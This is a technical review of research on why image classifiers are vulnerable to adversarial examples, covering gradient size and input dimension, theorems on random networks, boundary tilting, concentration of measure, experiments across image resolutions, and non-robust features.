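Trained weights are no longer random, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked whether the trend held after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which multiplied the number of values by up to 64 without adding information. For each size, they trained several convolutional networks with the same number of parameters, using PGD adversarial training at strengths from zero upwards. They attacked the networks with perturbations of up to 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of a grey level.

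After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew in proportion to √n, or about eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. Vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size, and at first accuracy barely fell. Stronger adversarial training eventually removed the dependence, but accuracy began to fall more noticeably at about that point. Strengthening the training further cut accuracy rapidly, even though many of the remaining adversarial changes were invisible to people.

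At a given accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. This makes sense because the larger images were made by copying pixels. A network can average the copies of each pixel without losing information, and an attacker who can change each copy by at most ε can change the average by at most ε. The extra vulnerability that came with ordinary training was therefore avoidable.

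Real high-resolution photographs contain extra detail, so the researchers repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, this time shrinking them from 256 pixels per side to smaller sizes. Vulnerability again rose with image size. But adversarial training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the benefit of the extra detail outweighed the increase in vulnerability.

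### What one gradient step does to a random network

A large gradient means the output starts to change quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will keep changing until the label flips. Four papers prove that the output does change that much in networks with random weights.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input and nearly every choice of weights, moving the input along the gradient in tiny steps changes the sign of the output within a distance of about 1/√n times the input's length, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem requires no assumption about the data distribution, so it applies even to tasks that another classifier, such as a person, could do robustly. Daniely and Schacham regard those tasks as the ones that matter.

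Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that a single step is enough in networks with one hidden layer. Scale the input to a length of √n. With high probability, three things are then true:

- The output is about 1 in size.
- The gradient has a length of about 1.
- A move of length r changes the gradient by only about r/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

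The attacker needs a step of about length 1 to cancel the output, and the gradient hardly changes over that distance. The output may be very complicated over distances close to √n, but the attack never goes that far. In experiments with up to six hidden layers, the smallest successful step stayed roughly the same length when the inputs and layers grew.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to any fixed number of layers. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. They prove only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for the attack. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continued this work with convolutional networks.

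| Result | Layers | Condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many tiny steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two | Less than exponential in n; for ReLUs, also somewhat more than n | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | No layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Two or more | Grows with n, at any rate | One step |

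The condition on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the number of layers grows like a power of n, a random network can give almost the same output for every input. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it is useless as a classifier. For moderate depths, their bound on the step length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it guarantees less for deeper networks.

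None of these theorems is about a trained network, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks of two to eight layers trained to tell odd digits from even ones. They scaled the digit images to a length of 28, and for most images a change of a few units was enough to fool the network. Montanari and Wu also cite a theorem by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir that trained two-layer networks are not robust when there are at most about √n training examples. For CIFAR-10 images that limit would be about 55, far below the 50,000 in the actual training set.

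### If networks are nearly linear, why do iterated attacks work better?

The gradient of an exactly linear function is the same everywhere, so an attacker would gain nothing by recomputing it. But the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against one-step attacks withstood those attacks and failed completely under PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, so the network cannot have been close to linear.

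That network is a special case, though. Training against a one-step attack lowers the loss at the point where the step lands, and it can do this by making the network curve sharply near the input while leaving it vulnerable in other directions. Bubeck and colleagues note that theory has yet to explain this fully.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much less curvature in their CIFAR-10 networks. The average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability to PGD almost perfectly, whatever the training method. Penalising large gradients, without accounting for curvature, gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as PGD training. But their budget in these tests was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the common budget of 8/255. Curvature has more effect over longer distances, so the linear approximation is less reliable at the larger budget.

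*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the basic assumption of the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions, is exactly linear within each one, and changes slope at the borders between them. The line from an image to its one-step adversarial version crossed many regions, typically more than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption.

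The finding rules out exact linearity, but a path can cross many borders while the slope changes only slightly at each. In the random networks of Bubeck and Bartlett, neurons also switch on and off along the attacker's path, yet the proofs show that the gradient hardly changes. Refuting approximate linearity would require measuring the size of the slope changes rather than counting them.

There is also evidence that near-linearity alone does no harm. Bartlett and colleagues cite a training method by Qin, Martens and colleagues that keeps a network nearly linear around each input but makes it robust to single-step attacks. A steep slope makes a network vulnerable, and linearity mainly makes that slope easy for an attacker to use.

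### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin raised a different objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). Some linear classifiers are robust, so linearity in many dimensions can't be a sufficient explanation. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019) also counts robust linear classifiers as evidence against the linearity hypothesis.

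Tanay and Griffin argue instead that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data, which can happen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose each example has two values, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and x₂ is always 0. A classifier that checks whether x₁ > 0 is always right, and its boundary is at distance 1 from every example. A classifier that checks whether x₁ + 10x₂ > 0 is also always right, but its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from every example, because the large weight on x₂, which never varies in the data, tilts the boundary toward them. An attacker can then change the predicted label with a small perturbation, mostly to x₂.

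They measure the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. They argue that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting and that suitable regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, prevents them.

Boundary tilting and the √n result are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because high resolution adds directions in which the data don't vary, and random initialisation tilts the boundary into them. When gradient descent trains a single linear neuron, every update to the weights is a combination of training inputs. If the data never vary in some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, but its copied pixels vary in at most 3,072 independent ways. In the other 193,536 directions,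 the starting weights remain after training, with a combined length of about 0.99.

Real networks are more complicated, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw something similar. During training, the gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap widened with √n. They suggest that away from the training examples, networks' gradients tend to return to something like their values before training.

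Tilting also explains why dimension alone does not determine whether a classifier is vulnerable. A linear classifier in a million dimensions is robust if its weight vector points straight from one class to the other and the classes are far apart.

### Comparing networks with the best classifier

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* that the gap in robustness between neural networks and classifiers that are robust in high dimensions can grow with √n.

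In their simplest case, there are n random points with n values each, and every point has its own label. Any two points are at least about √(2n) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point withstands any change of up to half that distance, or about 39 for n = 3,072. If a linear network's score for each label is exactly 1 on the matching point and 0 on all the others, its weights for that label must be perpendicular to the other n − 1 points, which leaves only one possible direction. A random point extends only about 1 unit in that direction, although its full length is about √n. The rest of the point doesn't affect the label's score, so a change of roughly constant length is enough to alter the label, however large n is.

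Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. The idea goes back to *Trust but Verify* (2019), which points out that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores, so a small change to the pixels can move the scores into another class's region. On its own, this argument would imply that even a robust classifier is vulnerable, because every classifier reduces its input to a label. Gao and colleagues add the comparison with the best classifier. In their account, a network's robustness as a share of the best possible is roughly the cosine of the angle between the network's gradient and the direction to the nearest point of another class. This is close to Tanay and Griffin's measure of tilt. In the example with the tilted boundary, the cosine and the remaining share of robustness are both 0.1.

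In Gao and colleagues' example, even the best classifier withstands random changes about √n times the length of the worst chosen change. The original linear argument explains why chosen changes do more harm than random ones, but this gap can't explain why the network does worse than the best classifier.

The experiments support the geometric argument more than the predicted rate of growth. In small artificial tasks with 12 input values, linear networks reached on average 36% of the best possible robustness, close to the predicted 33%, and networks with ReLUs reached about 33%. For MNIST, the researchers erased part of each of five 7s until the network read it as a 1, and took half the size of that edit as the change needed to alter a person's reading. The attack needed a change between 25% and 82% as large. If robustness fell short by a full factor of √n, the attack would need about 4%.

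For four ImageNet photographs of springer spaniels, the attack needed only 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. That distance is a doubtful measure, because the photographs also differ in pose and background. Even so, the shortfall is much smaller than a factor of √n, which would reduce the percentage to at most 0.3% for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels or more. The theorem gives the loss in constructed cases, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it needs to be extended to more general data and training methods.

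### What follows for larger models

The account predicts that making a network wider will have little effect by itself. In random networks, the length of the gradient doesn't depend on width, and Montanari and Wu show that even unlimited width leaves these networks vulnerable. Width could still help indirectly because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a network with enough hidden neurons can represent a robust function, which a linear model often cannot. But training has to find that function. The prediction for depth is similar within the range the theorems cover.

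Longer training could make a model more vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients grew considerably during the last few points of improvement in test accuracy, and that stopping training early worked as a defence. A developer who trains a model for longer to gain a little accuracy may therefore lose robustness, whereas the concentration theorems predict that robustness rises as the error rate falls.

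The account predicts a definite rate only for growth in resolution. If an image's height and width double and nothing else changes, n quadruples, and the change per value needed to fool an ordinarily trained network halves. Mean squared distortion falls to a quarter, while the L2 norm of the change stays the same. In the seed photographs of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, however, the distortion needed to fool a network fell much more slowly than the √n rate as the images grew. Average pooling, gradient penalties and adversarial training can all weaken the dependence on n.

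## Whether real images fit the assumptions, and what higher resolution does

The concentration theorems guarantee adversarial examples only when the data are spread out over the space of possible inputs. Real images may not be, since photographs of one kind of object take up very little of that space. Researchers have measured how far real images depart from this assumption, and have prepared the same images at several sizes to check whether the larger ones are easier to attack.

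### Robust classifiers need localized data

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data lie mostly in a tiny part of the space. They call such data "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, a very different property.

Let the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose that a classifier stays correct on a share 1 − δ of the data under any L2 change of up to ε. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its examples in a region with a volume of at most

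C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. The proof takes three steps:

1. Overall robust accuracy is an average over the classes, so it must reach at least 1 − δ on some class.
2. The examples of that class that withstand the attack lie at least ε inside the region with the class's label.
3. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about volumes, stripping a layer of thickness ε from this region leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume, which is less than exp(−nε).

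With 3,072 values and ε = 0.01, the part left over is at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the region.

This localization condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The proof also assumes that the data stay at least 0.1 away from the surface of the ball. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface, so in 3,072 dimensions this assumption alone confines the data to less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the ball's volume. Localization is therefore normal in high dimensions, and we can infer little from finding it in images about whether a robust classifier exists.

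The classes must also be far enough apart. Suppose each class has a region that holds at least 1 − δ of its examples, and at most a fraction β of the class lies within 2ε of another class's region. Pal and his co-authors show that some classifier then errs on at most δ + β of the data under attacks of size up to ε. This classifier gives a class's label to every point that is within ε of that class's region and of no other. If an example starts in its own class's region and more than 2ε from the others, an attack leaves it within ε of its own region and more than ε from the others, so it keeps the correct label.

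In one of their examples, the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing about one of the two classes, because that class's density has no upper limit. The class is concentrated around one pole of the sphere, with its distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class evenly fills the rest of the surface. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move points by up to 0.01 can push a tenth of the concentrated class across the cut, but almost none of the other class, because hardly any of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies that close to a pole.

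### How fast errors grow in real data sets

For real images, nobody can compute the regions that Pal's sufficient condition requires, but researchers can measure concentration. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for a region that holds a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when widened by the budget. If a classifier were wrong only inside that region, its error rate under attack would be the share of images in the widened region.

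For L∞ budgets, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, one such region held 5.9% of the test images and grew to 18.1% at a budget of 8/255. To compare this with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had a clean error rate of 12.7%, they searched again for regions of about that size. The best one grew to 29%, whereas the network was wrong on 53% of the images under attack. On MNIST, the region grew to 8.3%, close to the network's 10.7% error under attack.

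A better search showed that the MNIST network was further from the limit than the small gap had suggested. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, which grow least under some normal distributions. They first tested both methods on normally distributed points in 784 dimensions, where they could calculate the right answer.

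| Data | L∞ budget | Share in the region before widening | After widening, boxes (2019) | After widening, half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution (exact answer 26.0%) | 1.0 | about 5% | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | about 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | about 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | about 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | about 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

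Concentration of measure would therefore allow a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean error rate of 5% to keep a robust accuracy of almost 94% at 8/255. A better search could only raise that figure. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable on these data sets. They haven't shown that anyone could train such a classifier, which is assumed to label every image outside its error region correctly.

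### Errors where people hesitate

That classifier would also make odd mistakes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives an example with two normally distributed classes. The region that grows least is a half-space on the side of one class farthest from the other. The inputs there are the easiest to classify, so no sensible classifier would get only those wrong.

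They therefore restricted the search to regions containing the kind of images that real networks get wrong. Several people had labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and Zhang and Evans scored each image's label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 60% of people see a cat, 40% see a dog and the official label is "cat", the score is 0.8. The average score was below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassified. For classifiers with a clean error rate of at least 8%, requiring an average score of at least 0.17 lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached a robust accuracy of 66%.

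A better search might raise the 82%, which is not a proven upper limit. The restricted search built its regions from cubes, much like the boxes that had given loose estimates before. Even if the 82% is accurate, 16 points of the shortfall remain unexplained.

Ambiguous images don't explain most of the failures either. When Zhang and Evans had one robust network abstain on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. More than 80% of the test images have uncertainty below 0.1, which means people label them almost unanimously, so at least half of this network's failures under attack must involve such images.

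### Enlarged digits

These measurements all come from small images, and concentration might matter more in large ones. Shafahi and colleagues considered the simplest way to enlarge an MNIST digit, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, and proved that this only rescales the limit on robustness. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable on a share p of a class at an L2 budget of ε, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable on at least the same share at bε, and the converse also holds.

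The proof turns each kind of classifier into the other:

- A classifier of enlarged digits can handle an original digit if one copies the pixels first. Copying multiplies the L2 length of an attacker's change by b.
- A classifier of original digits can handle an enlarged one if one first averages each block. Averaging shrinks a change of length bε to at most ε.

The number of values grows by b², so the mean squared distortion at the limit stays the same. In the cube theorem, each class's density cap rises exactly fast enough to offset the growth in dimension.

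Ordinary training doesn't preserve this equality. Shafahi and colleagues found that networks trained this way were far easier to fool on enlarged digits than on the originals. After adversarial training, the L2 change that the networks withstood doubled when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels per side and doubled again at 112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The researchers suspect that these networks were near the limit. But the doubling is weak evidence for that, because any network that averages the copied pixels would show it, even one that was easy to fool on the original digits.

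Shafahi and colleagues also compared two data sets of nearly equal dimension: digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, with 3,136 values, and CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so the content of the images matters as well as their dimension. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to CIFAR-10 classes being more spread out, which would tighten the limit on how robust any classifier can be. Later measurements make this unlikely to be the main reason. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region containing 5.1% of CIFAR-10 images, and expanding it by an L2 distance of 0.98 raised that share to only 6.6%.

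### How localized photographs are

Because copying pixels adds no detail, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with large images and shrank them, using three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

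They first measured localization. For each class, they found the directions along which the images vary independently and built the smallest box along those directions that contained every image. If the volume of the box is exp(−λn), then exp(−λ) is the typical side length, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. Over the same range of resolutions, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

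A class that fits into such a box must have a density of at least exp(λn) somewhere. In the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, the limit on the share of safe images then becomes roughly exp(n(λ − πγ)), where γ is the mean squared distortion. The limit is useful only if it is below 1, which requires γ to exceed about λ/π. For the smallest VegSeed images, this threshold is about 0.25, enough distortion to turn any picture uniformly grey. The attacks in this study needed a distortion of at most about 0.004 to reach 90% success against the most robust networks, so the theorem guarantees nothing about attacks that small.

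The increase of λ with resolution is less certain than the localization. A box with n sides requires more than n images, and a 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 values. The researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals, and VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. So few images vary too little in some of the 27,648 directions, which makes the box too thin there. This effect alone would raise λ by more than 0.3 between the smallest and largest sizes even with 30,000 independent images of random static, and variations on 300 photographs are much less independent.

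### The same images at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the attacks on images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They tested three convolutional networks (MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50) and a small classifier that takes its input from CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on pictures and text from the web. They tested each design in four versions: without a defence, with JPEG compression of the input, with a denoising step, and with adversarial training. They trained a network for every combination of design, version and resolution on each of three image collections, 192 networks in total.

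The researchers looked for the smallest change that would fool each network on each image it had classified correctly, and recorded the mean squared distortion at which 90% of the attacks succeeded. The table gives this distortion, in millionths, for the most robust network at each resolution, and the same result converted to L2.

| Collection | Measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | From 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
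| VegSeed | Mean squared distortion | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15 times smaller |
| VegSeed | L2 norm | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 times larger |
| Food-30 | Mean squared distortion | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 | 5.6 times smaller |
| Food-30 | L2 norm | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 2.6 times larger |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared distortion | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 22 times smaller |
| ResynthDB | L2 norm | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 times larger |

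On Food-30, the typical change per value fell from 4.5 grey levels to 1.9, and on ResynthDB it fell from 2.1 to 0.5. By this measure, higher resolution made every collection easier to attack, although the classes are far too localized for the concentration theorems to predict this. The total L2 change still grew in all three collections.

### Which theory predicts the rate

| Account | Fall in mean squared distortion, 64 to 400 pixels | Change in L2 norm |
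|---|---|---|
| Concentration with a fixed density cap | 39 times | None |
| Gradients that grow with √n | 39 times | None |
| Limit for images enlarged by copying pixels | None | 6.25 times larger |
| Measured, most robust networks | 5.6 to 22 times | 1.3 to 2.6 times larger |

In both the concentration theorems and the gradient argument, the L2 change an attacker needs doesn't depend on the input dimension n, which grows 39-fold from 64 to 400 pixels per side. The two theories therefore predict the same rate, so an exact match would not have shown which was right. The measured rates for the most robust networks lie between this prediction and the limit for copied pixels.

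The individual networks vary much more. On Food-30, the distortion fell by a factor of 4.9 to 28, so all 16 combinations of design and defence needed a larger L2 change at 400 pixels than at 64. On ResynthDB, it fell by a factor of 6 to 342. Seven of the 16 combinations, all MobileNet or ResNet-50, exceeded a factor of 39 and so needed a smaller L2 change at high resolution, which neither theory predicts. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, the L2 change fell from 0.93 to 0.32.

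Since these classes violate the assumption of a fixed density cap, the concentration theorems can't explain the trend as they stand. The gradient argument doesn't need that assumption, and it applies most directly to networks without a defence. In those networks the distortion fell, as the argument predicts, by a factor of 6.5 to 28 on Food-30 and 8 to 132 on ResynthDB, but dimension alone clearly doesn't set the rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

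### What else changes with resolution

The CLIP networks complicate the comparison because they resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the encoder always receives 150,528 values. With a 64-pixel image, the attacker controls only 12,288 values, and resizing spreads each change over several neighbouring pixels. With a 256-pixel image, the attacker controls more values than the encoder receives. The fall in distortion between those sizes could come from the attacker's control over more values, since the encoder's input dimension stays the same.

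Even this explanation is weak between 256 and 400 pixels, where the attacker already has enough values to control the encoder's whole input. Yet the distortion needed to fool the undefended CLIP network fell by a further factor of 1.8 on Food-30 and 2.6 on ResynthDB. One possible cause is the resizing step, which may give some original pixels more weight than others.

Adversarial training probably became weaker as the images grew. The training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had a fixed L2 length, as is usual for this kind of attack, the total L2 change could not exceed 2. In mean squared distortion, that is 326 millionths for an image 64 pixels wide but only 8 millionths for one 400 pixels wide. If so, the much weaker training attacks could account for some of the lost robustness.

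Comparing only the most robust network at each resolution also means comparing different designs. On ResynthDB, the most robust network was MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, EfficientNet at 256, and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400. The distortion fell 22-fold across these networks, but only about 7-fold for CLIP with JPEG compression.

Higher resolution also gives a network more evidence. The generated pictures in ResynthDB were originally 1,024 pixels per side, and shrinking them to 64 may erase the faint traces that distinguish one generator from another. A network given larger pictures can use those traces, but a very small change may disturb them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution has a stronger effect in tasks that depend on weak cues. The networks for larger images were also more accurate on clean pictures, so they could still make fewer errors overall when the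 distortions were very small.

### Choosing the wrong answer

A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which might be much harder if that label covers only a small part of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. They assume that every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, whatever the number of dimensions. Widening the target label's region by

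ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is then enough to make it cover half the cube, and from there the usual concentration argument applies. The extra L2 distance doesn't depend on n. If 30 labels each cover an equal share of the cube, it is about 1.04.

The researchers conclude that the extra distance needed to choose the label, relative to the attacker's L2 budget, vanishes as n grows. But they hold the mean squared distortion fixed, which lets that budget grow with √n while the extra distance does not. If the attacker instead uses only as much distortion as necessary, and the density cap is fixed, neither the L2 change needed for 90% success nor the extra distance depends on n, so their ratio stays the same. The theorem also relies on the density assumption that these collections violate. And with 30 labels, the average label must cover 1/30 of the cube, but a particular label could cover almost none of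 it.

The researchers attacked the most robust networks with every wrong label as a target. The table shows the ratio of the mean squared distortion needed for 90% success in a targeted attack to that needed in an untargeted one. The first figure is the average over target labels, and the second is for the hardest target.

| Collection | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 / 6.25 | 3.32 / 4.50 | 2.17 / 2.97 | 2.25 / 3.15 |
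| Food-30 | 3.56 / 5.46 | 3.17 / 5.00 | 2.92 / 4.15 | 2.63 / 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 / 6.46 | 2.27 / 3.41 | 2.52 / 3.71 | 3.90 / 6.48 |

The ratio fell with resolution on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the exceptions to numerical error, since the changes there are extremely small. When the attacker chose the label, the necessary change was 1.5 to 2 times as long in L2 norm on average, and at most about 2.5 times as long for the hardest target. In practice, the attacker could produce any target label from any true class.

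## Non-robust features, the useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs contain many useful patterns that people can't see, like the faint traces left by AI image generators. Training makes a network use any pattern that helps it predict the label, visible or not. The linear account leaves open why training doesn't remove a network's sensitivity to thousands of tiny changes. On this view, the sensitivity remains because it makes the network more accurate.

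### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature broadly, as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three kinds:

- A useful feature tends to have the same sign as the label: the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- A robust feature stays useful under attack: the average of y · f(x + δ) is above zero even when the attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each input.
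- A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered inputs, but the attacker can push that average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

The ordinary training loss depends only on how useful a feature is. Suppose each input has two independent, normally distributed values. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first value alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time. The second alone is wrong about three times in ten million, because 0.1 is five standard deviations from zero. An attacker who can change each value by 0.15 hardly affects the first but reverses the sign of the second.

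The most accurate classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, so the first value gets a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 250. Its boundary passes within 0.12 of each class average. A classifier that used only the first value would have its boundary at a distance of 1 from each average, but would make far more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

In Tanay and Griffin's example of a tilted boundary, the second value carried no information, so a penalty on large weights could remove the weakness without lowering accuracy, whereas in this example removing the weakness lowers accuracy. This example has only two dimensions, so non-robust features don't require many.

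Ilyas and colleagues analysed the general case of normally distributed classes like these and found that vulnerability depends on how unevenly the data vary. For a fixed total variance, it is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training leaves the estimated class averages unchanged but makes the classifier treat directions in which the data vary little as if they varied more, so it relies on those directions less.

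### Two experiments on real images

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to strip non-robust features from a training set. The network's next-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, which they took to be the robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until its numbers matched those of the first image. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Any other pattern in it came from the randomly chosen image, so it was unrelated to the label.

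They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. It classified the original test images well and kept good accuracy under attack, though it fell short of the network used to make the images. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data contain few non-robust features.

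The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Take a training image, for instance of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store it with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

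One version assigned each image a random target class. Another gave every image of a class the same target, so all the dogs were labeled "cat". Both versions were run on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs grouped into a few broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
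| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results with a fixed target are more surprising, because a network that learned only what people see in those images would label every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The changes that fooled the original network must therefore contain patterns that also occur in images of real cats.

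Non-robust features could also explain why one altered image fools several networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

### Many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents an earlier model that includes dimension. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong feature that equals the label with some probability, such as 95%. It also has d weak features, which are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean 3/√d times the label.

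A weak feature is almost useless alone, but a classifier can average all d of them. Averaging leaves the mean at 3/√d and shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 6/√d towards the other class moves the mean to −3/√d, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time.

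| Weak features (d) | Mean of each | Accuracy of one alone | Accuracy of all together | Shift per feature | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.054 | 52.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | 0.1% |
| 150,528 | 0.0077 | 50.3% | 99.9% | 0.0155 | 0.1% |

If these features were pixel values with a standard deviation of a quarter of the pixel range, the attack would have to change each value by about seven grey levels with 3,072 features and by about one with 150,528. The L2 norm of the shift is 6 in both cases. The gradient argument predicts the same √n pattern for a classifier with random weights, but here the classifier is well chosen.

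More features make an input easier to attack only if each carries less evidence. That holds here because we assume that each feature's mean shrinks as d grows, which spreads the same total evidence over more features. If the mean stayed at 0.054, a classifier with 150,528 features would be almost perfect, and the attacker would still need to shift each feature by as much as before.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks became more vulnerable on enlarged images. This model can't explain that result, because enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no independent features. Leftover random weights can explain it.

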